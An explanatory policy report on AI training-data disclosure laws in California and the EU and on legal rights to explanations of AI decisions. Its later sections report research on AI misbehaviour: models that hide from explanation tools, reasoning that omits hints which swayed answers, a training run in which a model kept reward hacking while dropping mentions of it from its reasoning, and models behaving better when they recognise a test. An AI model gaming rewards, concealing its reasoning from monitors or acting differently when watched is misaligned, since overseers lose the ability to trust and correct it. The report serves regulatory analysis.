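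Revenue is a better guide to who can afford lawyers and auditors, which is presumably why those laws reserve their heavier duties for developers earning over $500 million a year. But AI companies often raise and spend large sums before they sell much, so a laboratory with billions in investment and little revenue could release a frontier model and have to publish only the short report. A user threshold, such as the million monthly users in California's original marking law, reflects how many people are exposed to the product. However, three people with a popular free app could exceed it without earning enough to pay for compliance.

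California's AB 2013 and the AI Act's Article 53 have no such thresholds for the training data summary. The AI Act partly makes up for this by lowering maximum fines for small and medium-sized companies, but on its wording, this relief covers only fines under its main article on fines. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that this article sets each maximum as a percentage of turnover and a fixed sum, and that small and medium-sized companies face whichever is lower. A company counts as medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Fines on developers of general-purpose models come under a separate article, with a maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

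### The cost of not complying

The Act's enforcement framework took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act*, so developers can now weigh the cost of disclosing something against the cost of leaving it out. In New York, the penalty for a first violation will be up to $1 million once the RAISE Act takes effect in January. AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. California would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total would depend on how many violations a court counted for one missing summary.

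The table compares two imaginary developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe and the United States. The small one has 20 employees and $4 million in revenue, and its model is far below the frontier threshold. The large one has $20 billion in revenue and several frontier models. We assume that the small developer needs two people for six weeks to document its data and model, at $3,000 per person per week, and that the large one spends a hundred times as much. These costs are guesses, and the table treats a euro as worth a dollar.

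| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $4 million | $20 billion |
| Assumed cost of disclosure | $36,000 | $3.6 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.9% | 0.018% |
| Maximum EU fine, missing marks on AI content (Article 50) | $120,000 | $600 million |
| Maximum EU fine, missing training data summary (Article 53) | $15 million | $600 million |
| Maximum New York fine, first violation | Exempt | $1 million |
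| California fine, missing training data summary | $2,500 per violation | $2,500 per violation |

The small developer spends a hundredth as much, but that is fifty times as large a share of its revenue. If it sold only in California and expected to pay for a single violation, it would save money by ignoring the law. But in Europe, although no regulator is likely to fine a company nearly four times its annual revenue, a fine of $100,000 would be well within the limit. Complying would save the developer money if it thought the chance of such a fine was above 36%. Once it had written the European summary, it could adapt it for California at little extra cost.

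For the large developer, New York's fine is less than a third of the assumed cost of compliance and equals about 26 minutes of revenue. Only the European fine gives the developer a financial reason to comply. It may still comply everywhere, because business customers ask for the documents and breaking a safety law brings bad publicity.

The sums also leave out how other people may use the information. An honest account of risks can help an injured customer sue, as an honest list of data sources can help an author. Disclosure can also save money. The UK government notes that both sides in copyright disputes now spend heavily to force out facts that a disclosure might have supplied. But Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case over pirated books. A developer that fears a claim that large has good reason to keep its training data summary vague, and a fine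 of $2,500, or even $1 million, will not deter it.

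## Writing a training data summary that people can use

A training data summary can be accurate and comply with the law but still be useless to the people lawmakers had in mind. Suppose an illustrator wants to know whether a company trained an image generator on her drawings. If the company tells her only that it used publicly available images, some of them copyrighted, she still doesn't know whether hers were included. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that lawmakers often name a purpose, such as protecting copyright, and then require a disclosure that cannot serve it.

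### Five levels of disclosure

Shen and colleagues distinguish five levels of disclosure about training data:

1. A description of the data covers its size, the kinds of source, whether it includes personal or copyrighted material, and how the developer cleaned it.
2. A description of the supply chain covers who collected, sold, licensed or labelled the data, and on what terms.
3. An item query lets someone submit a web page, a book or a picture and get a yes-or-no answer about whether it is in the data.
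4. Samples let outsiders examine part of the data directly.
5. Full access gives them all of it.

The later levels generally place a greater burden on the developer, but they do not replace the earlier ones. Someone with the entire dataset still could not tell whether the people in it had consented, or what the workers who labelled it had earned.

The table below follows Shen and colleagues in matching common purposes to the least disclosure that would serve them. It also compares those disclosures with what California's AB 2013 and Article 53 of the EU's AI Act require.

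| Purpose | Least disclosure that would serve it | Do the two laws require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid products trained on personal data | Description of the data | Largely |
| Learn whether the developer licensed its data | Description of the supply chain | Only in outline |
| Learn whether one person's work or likeness is in the data | Item query | No |
| Find test questions in the training data, which would inflate a model's scores | Item query | No |
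| Judge whether the data represent a population | A large random sample, or full access | No |
| Avoid products that depend on underpaid or forced labour | Description of the supply chain, including pay | No |

The illustrator needs an item query, but none of the laws that Shen and colleagues examined gives her one. Supplying one would not be simple, because the developer may have a cropped or resized copy of her drawing, or a collage that includes it, and someone has to decide whether that counts as a match. Short or common passages of text raise the same difficulty.

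Even the right disclosure may not achieve its purpose. If American courts settle on treating AI training as fair use, the illustrator could learn that a company used her work and still have no claim against it. For a lawmaker who wants to prevent discrimination, test results on the finished model are better evidence than disclosures about data, because a developer can correct for skewed data during training or produce a biased model from a balanced dataset.

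### What the two laws require

AB 2013 and Article 53 only require developers to describe their training data. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, lists the twelve items a California summary must cover. In Europe, developers must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

| Topic | AB 2013 | EU template |
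|---|---|---|
| Sources | Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets, with links; names of other private datasets only if publicly known |
| Web crawling | No separate item | Crawler's name, behaviour and dates; kinds of site; list of the top domains |
| Size | Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | One of three broad bands each for text, images, audio and video |
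| Content | Types of data point; how the data serve the system's purpose | Types of content; languages |
| Copyright and licences | Whether the data include protected material; whether the developer bought or licensed them | Whether the developer has licences from rights holders; how it respects opt-outs |
| Personal data | Whether the data include personal or aggregate consumer information | Whether the developer trained on its users' data, and from which products |
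| Processing | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why | How it removed illegal content |
| Dates | When it collected the data and first used them | Latest date of collection |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used any | Types, and the models that generated them |

California's bill was originally more demanding. According to Shen and colleagues, legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and allowed ranges instead of figures after companies objected that the terms were vague and threatened their trade secrets. In Europe, the campaign group Open Future had proposed that developers state the exact size and composition of their datasets. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* complains that the AI Office settled for broad ranges.

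The European form is still more useful to the illustrator because it requires the developer to name any large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. If that dataset is a downloadable collection of images, she can search it herself, so the description works almost as well as an item query.

She can also look through the domain list. A large developer must list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, by amount of content. If it took material from 5 million domains, the list would have 500,000 names. It would probably include a big art-sharing site, but she couldn't tell from that whether the crawler reached her page there. Her own small site would probably be missing. A small or medium-sized developer only has to list 5% of its domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

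The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a domain that the summary doesn't list. This would help an illustrator whose site contains only her own work, since a yes would make it very likely that the training data included it.

The form is weakest on licensed material. The developer only has to say whether it has licences and for which types of content. The Commission reasons that rights holders already know about the licences because they are parties to the contracts. That is true for a publisher, but an illustrator may not know that their picture agency has licensed its whole archive.

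### What developers published in California

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few short paragraphs. OpenAI states that it uses public data, data from partners, information from its users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the size as "trillions of tokens" and says that some of the data may be copyrighted or personal. It also says that it began collecting the data in about 2018.

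Google was similarly brief, covering products from advertising tools to YouTube and Gemini in a single statement. Shen and colleagues quote the statement, in which Google acknowledged that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright" and said outright that some contain personal information.

Anthropic's summary was the fullest of the three and addressed the statutory items one at a time. According to Goodwin, it disclosed that Anthropic gathers public web pages with a general-purpose crawler, which OpenAI did not mention, and described some of its methods for obscuring sensitive data. Anthropic said that the data it collects from the internet contains personal information only "incidentally".

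The extra length helps less than one might hope. The first item in the statute is the "sources or owners of the datasets", yet neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named any dataset. Goodwin suggests that both applied the words "high-level summary" to each of the twelve items, so that a category such as "publicly available data" counts as a source. The illustrator learns much the same from all three companies: copyrighted pictures may be in the training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a Californian summary might, at best, give her a dataset and a collection period to check. xAI is challenging even this modest duty in court, arguing that it unconstitutionally demands the company's trade secrets.

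### Grading the European summaries

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab and the Mozilla Foundation have tried to measure whether the European form produces anything better. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) divides the form into 242 checks, so a developer's name and contact details, for example, count separately. An assessor scores each check 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the score by a weight for importance. Scores for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency grade, and scores for accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness grade.

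By 12 January 2026, five months after the duty began, an extensive search had found five documents. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
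| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The Microsoft document resembled the template but did not have its title, so the company may not have meant it as a legal summary. Microsoft answered one question about its use of data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

The assessors graded answers for clarity and completeness but could not check them against the underlying data. The second assessor reviewed the first one's scores rather than scoring independently, so their lack of disagreement is weak evidence that the scores are reliable. Developers with simple data sources can also score well because they have less to report. Bria AI said that it trained only on licensed data, about which the form requires very little, and several sections of its summary scored 100%. The framework also gives all eight sections equal weight in the overall grade, so a developer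 that leaves out its crawled domains, probably the most useful item on the form, loses marks in only one section.

### What changed when enforcement began

Large developers were slow to publish their summaries. Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published any in March 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, months after the model went on sale and three days before the AI Office could impose fines.

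A week after that, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported many new summaries. By early December the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 summaries, and all six companies that had no summary in January had published at least one. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary in August, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since published summaries too.

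The quality of published summaries is poor. Every OpenAI summary that the lab has graded received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Google's received a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness, and nearly all of Anthropic's received a C and a D+. Small or publicly funded projects received the top grades, led by the French start-up Pleias with an A+ in both categories.

The lab also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary and don't have one, including 14 from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. More surprisingly, it includes four from IBM and two from Writer, the two companies with the highest scores in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The lab calls the list preliminary, and it may have missed documents, since some of those it found were several links deep on a company's website. But an illustrator is unlikely to find a summary that experts could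 not.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for the flagship model it released in September, shows how a developer can fill in the whole form and reveal very little. OpenAI ticked the highest size band for text, images, audio and video. This reveals less than it seems to, because Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* found that the small SmolLM3 and OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 share the top band for text. The only dataset OpenAI named is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages released in dated versions. Like many other developers, OpenAI did not specify which versions it used, so nobody can look up the pages.

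The form requires a list of domains, but OpenAI gave categories instead, including "community and general-interest sites" and technical repositories. The AI Accountability Lab found in August that no developer had named the websites it crawled. When asked whether it had licensed data from rights holders, OpenAI ticked a third box of its own, marked "other", instead of "yes" or "no".

Some answers could mislead a hasty reader. OpenAI ticked "no" when asked whether it had trained the model on user interactions with "the AI model", but "yes" when asked about its other products, including ChatGPT. It presumably took the first question to mean conversations with GPT-6 Astra, which was not yet on sale. Someone reading only the first answer would conclude that OpenAI does not train on people's chats.

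The dates are also puzzling. OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018, but told Europeans that its web crawling ran from March 2013, before the company existed, to May 2026. It may be counting older archives or the age of the pages, but neither document explains the difference. Readers could notice it only because OpenAI had to answer a similar question twice.

### Why outsiders cannot check the answers

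A missing domain list is easy to notice, but it is much harder to check whether the answers a developer did give are true. Testing a chatbot can't show, for example, whether people consented to the use of their data, so a false answer about consent will be discovered only if a worker, a supplier or one of those people complains.

Researchers have developed membership tests to check whether a particular work was in the training data. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. The tester runs the suspect text through the model and records the probability of each word that came next. Training raises these probabilities for texts in the training data, so a high average suggests that the text was among them. Since some texts are easier to predict than others, the tester compares the result with similar texts that cannot have been in the data, such as essays the same author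 published after training ended. If the suspect essay averages 40% a word and twenty newer ones average 20% to 25%, the tester has fair evidence that the model was trained on it. For a drawing, the tester can add random noise and measure how accurately the model removes it.

The evidence is rarely so clear in practice. Newer essays may cover different subjects, and a well-known essay may be easy to predict because other websites quote it at length. One document among trillions of words may leave hardly any trace, and many companies do not show outsiders the probabilities.

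An author can ask a chatbot for the text of their novel. If it reproduces three pages, the author has strong evidence that the novel was in the training data, but if it doesn't, the author has learned almost nothing. Shen and colleagues explain that a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it in ordinary use. Even people who set out to extract training data recover only part of it.

Inspecting the training data directly also has limits. In the copyright case *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a federal court allowed the owners of the works to inspect the training data. An obvious way to do this is to search for runs of words that also appear in the work, but such a search misses paraphrases, translations and copies with typing errors. Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a language model completed passages word for word although none of their word sequences had been in its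 training data. The model had assembled them from fragments. A developer could therefore truthfully report that a search found no overlap, even though its model can output the passage.

Authors can get firmer evidence by hiding a marker in their work before they publish it. A newspaper could generate 1,000 random strings of letters, hide one in its articles and keep the other 999 secret. If a model wasn't trained on those articles, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will give the published string a higher probability than all the others. The test doesn't require comparison texts or guesses about what else was on the web. An illustrator can do something similar with a faint pattern in the pixels.

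Shen and colleagues describe such markers as indisputable evidence, but that applies only to a positive result. A developer's routine data cleaning may delete a meaningless string, and resizing a picture may destroy the pattern, so the absence of a signal does not prove that the developer didn't use the work. Markers also cannot help with work that was published without them. Cryptographic proofs of what data went into a model may eventually work better.

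None of these tests can show that a summary is complete, because the tester has to know what to look for. They can help to confirm that a developer used a dataset it listed, or to detect a particular work that it used but left out.

### The example of nutrition labels

Campaigners often cite American nutrition labels as a model for AI disclosure. Shen and colleagues also think the comparison fits, but their reason is that hardly anyone checks the labels.

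The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed standard labels in 1973. When it tested a random sample of products in 1994, it found that 48% misstated how much vitamin A and C they contained. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. These figures come from a 2015 article by the law professor Lisa Heinzerling. They are old and don't show how large the errors were, but they show that errors can be widespread even under a familiar, long-standing disclosure rule.

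AI regulators are less able to verify disclosures than the FDA, which employs many scientists and can have a laboratory measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice. No comparable test exists for the share of copyrighted pictures in an image generator's training data, and few government agencies employ anyone who would know how to attempt the measurement.

Private lawsuits have not filled the gap. American consumers have no federal right to sue over a false food label, though competitors do. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the juice maker POM Wonderful could sue Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate juice, but a jury later found for Coca-Cola. Federal regulators had investigated POM's own health claims. An AI company could in principle sue a rival over a false training data summary, but doing so would invite scrutiny of its own summary.

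The illustrator would have little reason to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, the likely route for enforcing AB 2013. She would have to show that she lost money because the company failed to disclose its use of copyrighted work, not because it used the work. Even then, she could win only an order to comply or the return of what she had lost, which would be worth far less to her than a copyright claim.

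Labels can also become less informative when companies are cautious. After American food companies were required to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because a company is less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. Phrases such as "may include" in training data summaries protect AI developers in the same way. A developer that warns of copyrighted and personal data in every summary can hardly be accused of hiding it, but customers can't use those warnings to tell its models apart.

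### What a standard form and a named enforcer can fix

Supporters of disclosure can blame these faults on weak enforcement, and Europe has provided a rough test. Article 53 has a standard form and an enforcer that can impose large fines, while AB 2013 has no standard form and names no agency to enforce it. The six big developers had published nothing on the European form by January, when fines were still months away, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 summary is dated only days before fines became possible. The lab's count then rose from 39 summaries in early August to 80 in December. The timing is hard to explain without the threat of fines, but that threat does not explain the whole increase, because some of the new summaries are for new models.

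The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a tool for complaints. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the European Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and had contacted developers that had not published the form. A company that keeps ignoring such requests risks a fine for that alone.

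California is further behind. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce AB 2013. In October, *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) still discussed enforcement as a possibility. Shen and colleagues recommend that any such law name one responsible agency, fund it properly and set penalties in proportion to the violation. They also want companies to submit their summaries to one public website in a common format, which would at least save readers from searching company help pages.

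Better wording could easily fix several other faults. The Commission could refuse a form without a domain file, require the version of every public dataset, and split the top size band. It could also require a separate summary for each model whose data differ. These changes would reveal little secret information. If a developer crawls the web openly, the sites it visits can already see its crawler, although competitors might still learn from the full list which sites it values.

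A regulator could also check the answers without examining every work. It could use the developer's own crawl records to work out which domains belong on the list, then check 30 of them at random. If the developer had left off a tenth of the required domains, the regulator would have a 96% chance of finding at least one omission (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>). The developer could falsify the records, but that would take several employees, any of whom might report it. The European Commission has ruled out checking whether a developer used specific content, but it says the AI Office may verify whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, which arguably allows a test like this.

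The illustrator would still have no right to an answer about her drawings. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as introduced, came closer to giving her that right. It would have let copyright owners sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater, if they did not receive a list of materials or a notice that the bill required. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that OpenAI's copyright counsel advised legislators against requiring developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. The counsel pointed to the company's growing cooperation with rights holders, including a contract with the Associated Press. A news agency can ask about its archive while negotiating a contract, an opportunity that an illustrator working alone does not have.

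## Explaining how a system reached an output

If a bank in Europe refuses someone a loan after consulting an AI system, that person is legally entitled to an explanation of the decision. However, the bank may not be able to give one. Its staff can see the applicant's details and the resulting score, but not how the system got from one to the other, and the company that built the system may know little more.

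### What European law asks for

The older of the applicant's rights comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. If a company makes a significant decision about her entirely by computer, she can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about what this phrase covered, until the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of it in February 2025. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked for the reasons, the agency gave her information that made her credit standing look very good.

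The Court held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The company must do this even if the system is complex, and it cannot simply send her the algorithm, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible.

The AI Act extends the right to decisions that a human makes with the help of a high-risk system. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, covers most stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, but not critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person affected must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

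| Provision | Who explains to whom | What they must explain | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The company or public body to the person concerned | The logic it actually applied in a fully automated decision | 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer to the person concerned | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The developer to the deployer | How to interpret the outputs, and any built-in means of explaining them | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

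These dates do not clearly settle when a bank must start giving customers explanations. Holistic AI's *Article 113* states that the postponement of the high-risk duties also covers the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, but not Article 86. A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. If the bank is wrong, it already owes its customers explanations, while its supplier has another year before the AI Act obliges it to help. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) states that the Commission has until August 2027 to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

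The European Commission's *Article 13* also contains a loophole. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output, but the instructions need to describe the system's means of explaining an output only "where applicable". A developer that built no such feature could argue that it has nothing to describe.

Neither article prescribes a method. The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs warns in a manual for businesses that Article 86 gives no detailed instructions for complying. The consumer federation BEUC wants the EU to write some. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation should let people recognise a breach of the law, such as a human check that never took place, and that a company refusing to explain should promptly say why. BEUC also argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful" carries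 over to the AI Act. That seems likely, since both rights exist to help people challenge decisions.

### Why there is no readable rule

Some credit scores are easy to explain. On a traditional scorecard, an applicant might gain 40 points for a steady job and lose 15 for a missed payment, so the loan officer can point to the line that led to a rejection.

A neural network has no such lines. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. It does this thousands of times or more, then feeds the results into another layer that does the same. By the last layer, the effect of the applicant's income depends on her debts, her age and everything else in the file. A large language model uses many of the same weights whether it is assessing a CV or writing a poem.

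One response is that people can manage without understanding how a system works. *AI Governance Roundtable #2* (Chen, 2024), a record of a discussion among regulators, companies and academics in Singapore, compares AI to aspirin, which doctors prescribed long before they knew how it worked. Patients needed to know only the dose and the warnings. That is a fair defence of system cards, but it doesn't help someone who has been refused a loan, who, unlike a patient with a headache, has a decision to contest.

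Companies therefore construct explanations after the event, and the applicant has to hope that they match what the system did.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the score. The best-known version uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Suppose a model estimates a 0.80 chance that an applicant will default, and the bank refuses her. To explain the score, an analyst reveals her details to the model one at a time, records how far each one moves the estimate, and averages the movements over every possible order. Formally, the Shapley value of input i out of n inputs is

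φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is any set of the other inputs, including the empty set, and v(S) is the score when the model has only the inputs in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly those inputs come before i.

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the analyst fills each gap with values from a comparison group and averages the resulting scores. If all of the applicant's inputs are missing, the result is the group's average score. The table shows the calculation for two inputs and two comparison groups.

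| What the model knows about her | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants in her occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither income nor debt | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Income only | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Debt only | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Income's share** | **0.30** | **0.05** |
| **Debt's share** | **0.20** | **0.15** |

In the middle column, if the analyst reveals income first, the score rises by 0.20, from 0.30 to 0.50. If income comes second, the score rises by 0.40, from 0.40 to 0.80. Income therefore adds 0.30 on average. Debt adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second, an average of 0.20. The two shares add up to 0.50, which is the gap between her score and the group's average. Shapley values always add up to this gap.

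In the right-hand column, income adds 0.05 in either order and debt adds 0.15. The main reason for the refusal has changed from income to debt, although the applicant, the model and the score are the same. Both calculations are correct, because she earns little compared with applicants in general but a normal amount for her occupation.

The bank can therefore choose which reason to give the applicant, and it may have a motive to hide one. Suppose the model penalises her postcode, and most people there belong to one ethnic group. If the bank compares her only with applicants from the same postcode, replacing her postcode with theirs never changes the model's output, so the postcode's Shapley value is exactly zero. A rule that accepts Shapley values as an explanation should at least require the bank to name the comparison group, and a regulator could go further and set the group in advance.

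Analysts must also choose how to fill gaps, and filling them at random can create people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work history. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this weakness by building a model that discriminated by race on real people but not on artificial ones. The attribution software then attributed the model's decisions to innocuous factors. The number of combinations also doubles with each added input, and twenty inputs produce more than a million. Analysts therefore usually work from a sample, so a second run may give slightly different shares.

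A reader can also mistake the result for advice. A share of 0.30 for income does not mean a pay rise would get the applicant the loan.

### The model's written reasoning

Attribution works poorly for a language model that reads a twenty-page application, because scoring each word's contribution to the output would explain little. Many recent models write out their reasoning in plain language before they answer, and this can serve as an explanation, but only if it mentions what actually determined the answer.

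Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that the user favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably swayed it, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that such hints changed the answer, on average, 20.2% of the time in the least susceptible of twelve models and 44.6% in the most susceptible.

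In earlier tests, the models often did not mention the hints. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reported much higher rates for models with public weights. It examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer, and checked both the reasoning and the final answer for any mention of the hint.

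| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning therefore mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases. The later study tested different models from Anthropic's and searched for keywords, so its result does not show that models have become more likely to disclose what influenced their answers. The search would have counted reasoning that mentioned the hint in passing but gave another reason for the answer.

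The gap between the reasoning and the answer is better evidence, since the same search covered both. In more than half of the cases, an influence appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Several leading developers show users only a summary of the reasoning, so a rule about explanations has to specify which text the deployer must keep and hand over.

Written reasoning is more useful for catching misconduct than for explaining one decision. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning detected problems better than one with access only to its actions and outputs. They judged most leading models fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable, and found that longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor. A monitor that misses one case in ten may still be useful, but if one explanation in ten omits the real reason for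 a decision, a rejected applicant cannot tell whether hers is accurate.

Developers can also accidentally make the reasoning less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which penalties for cheating were based partly on what the model wrote in its reasoning. This cheating, known as reward hacking, meant taking shortcuts to earn a good score without properly doing the task. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the vocabulary of cheating became 61% less frequent during training. But signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

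If those signs track the real number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it left out of its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less than it was. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention it less often.

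This was only one small run, but it is a warning to regulators. If a law penalised developers for embarrassing passages in a model's reasoning, the easiest way to comply would be to train the model to stop writing them. Requiring developers to publish the reasoning could have a similar effect, because a company that expects customers to read the reasoning will want it to look good. It would be safer to require developers to report whether they trained a model on the content of its reasoning, and how often the model mentions planted hints.

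### Reading the model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to avoid this problem by studying the calculation itself. While a model processes a text, each layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers often train a second, simpler network to rewrite the activations as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at once. They look at which texts make a feature active, guess what it represents, and strengthen or suppress it to see whether the output changes as they expect.

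This last step gives interpretability an advantage over written reasoning, because it tests whether the supposed cause has an effect. For example, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the approximate total while another computed the last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of adding the digits and carrying the one, which did not match the computation the researchers had traced.

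The same researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they were studying a simplified substitute that left out part of the model's calculation. Tools have advanced since, but as of late 2026 nobody can give a complete account of why a large model produced a particular answer. A lender using such a model could not comply with a law that required a complete account for every refused loan.

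Interpretability can support narrower disclosures. For its 2025 system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic looked for internal features associated with recognising that a situation was a test. When researchers suppressed some of them, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This is useful to a regulator because it suggests that the model's ordinary test results were slightly too favourable. A developer could similarly check whether a hiring model internally represents an applicant's sex, and whether suppressing that feature changes how the model ranks applicants.

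If the ranking changes, the developer has found a problem, but an unchanged ranking doesn't rule one out, because the model may hold the same information in a form that the tool misses. A developer should therefore report such a finding together with the intervention that tested it, and should not present a failed search as proof that a model doesn't use sex or race. Most deployers could not do this work themselves. A bank that rents a model over the internet, for example, has no access to its activations, and even an outside auditor needs special permission to see them.

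### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks much of this effort is misplaced. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could be used in its place. For decisions about loans, bail or medical treatment, she thinks developers should start with a model that people can understand.

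Rudin's best-known example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. Many American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula, for this. Researchers found a short list of rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. The list predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. It predicts no further arrest for everyone else.

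A defendant can see at once which rule applied and whether the court counted the previous offences correctly. Anyone can also see that the first rule treats young men differently from young women, and object to it. The list may be unfair, but people can see any unfairness in it, which they cannot do with COMPAS.

The usual objection is that simple models make more mistakes. Chen describes this trade-off as well documented and worries that strict rules on explanation would exclude the most powerful models from the decisions that matter most. Even a small loss of accuracy can be serious. A bank that handles 100,000 applications a year and loses half a percentage point of accuracy makes 500 more wrong decisions, and in some of them it will refuse people who would have repaid.

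Rudin replies that the trade-off is often a myth when the data are meaningful facts in a table, such as income, debts and missed payments. The objection is stronger for images, speech and long documents, where no short list of rules comes close to a neural network's accuracy. A patient would probably prefer an opaque scanner that finds more tumours to a readable one that misses them, if someone has tested both properly.

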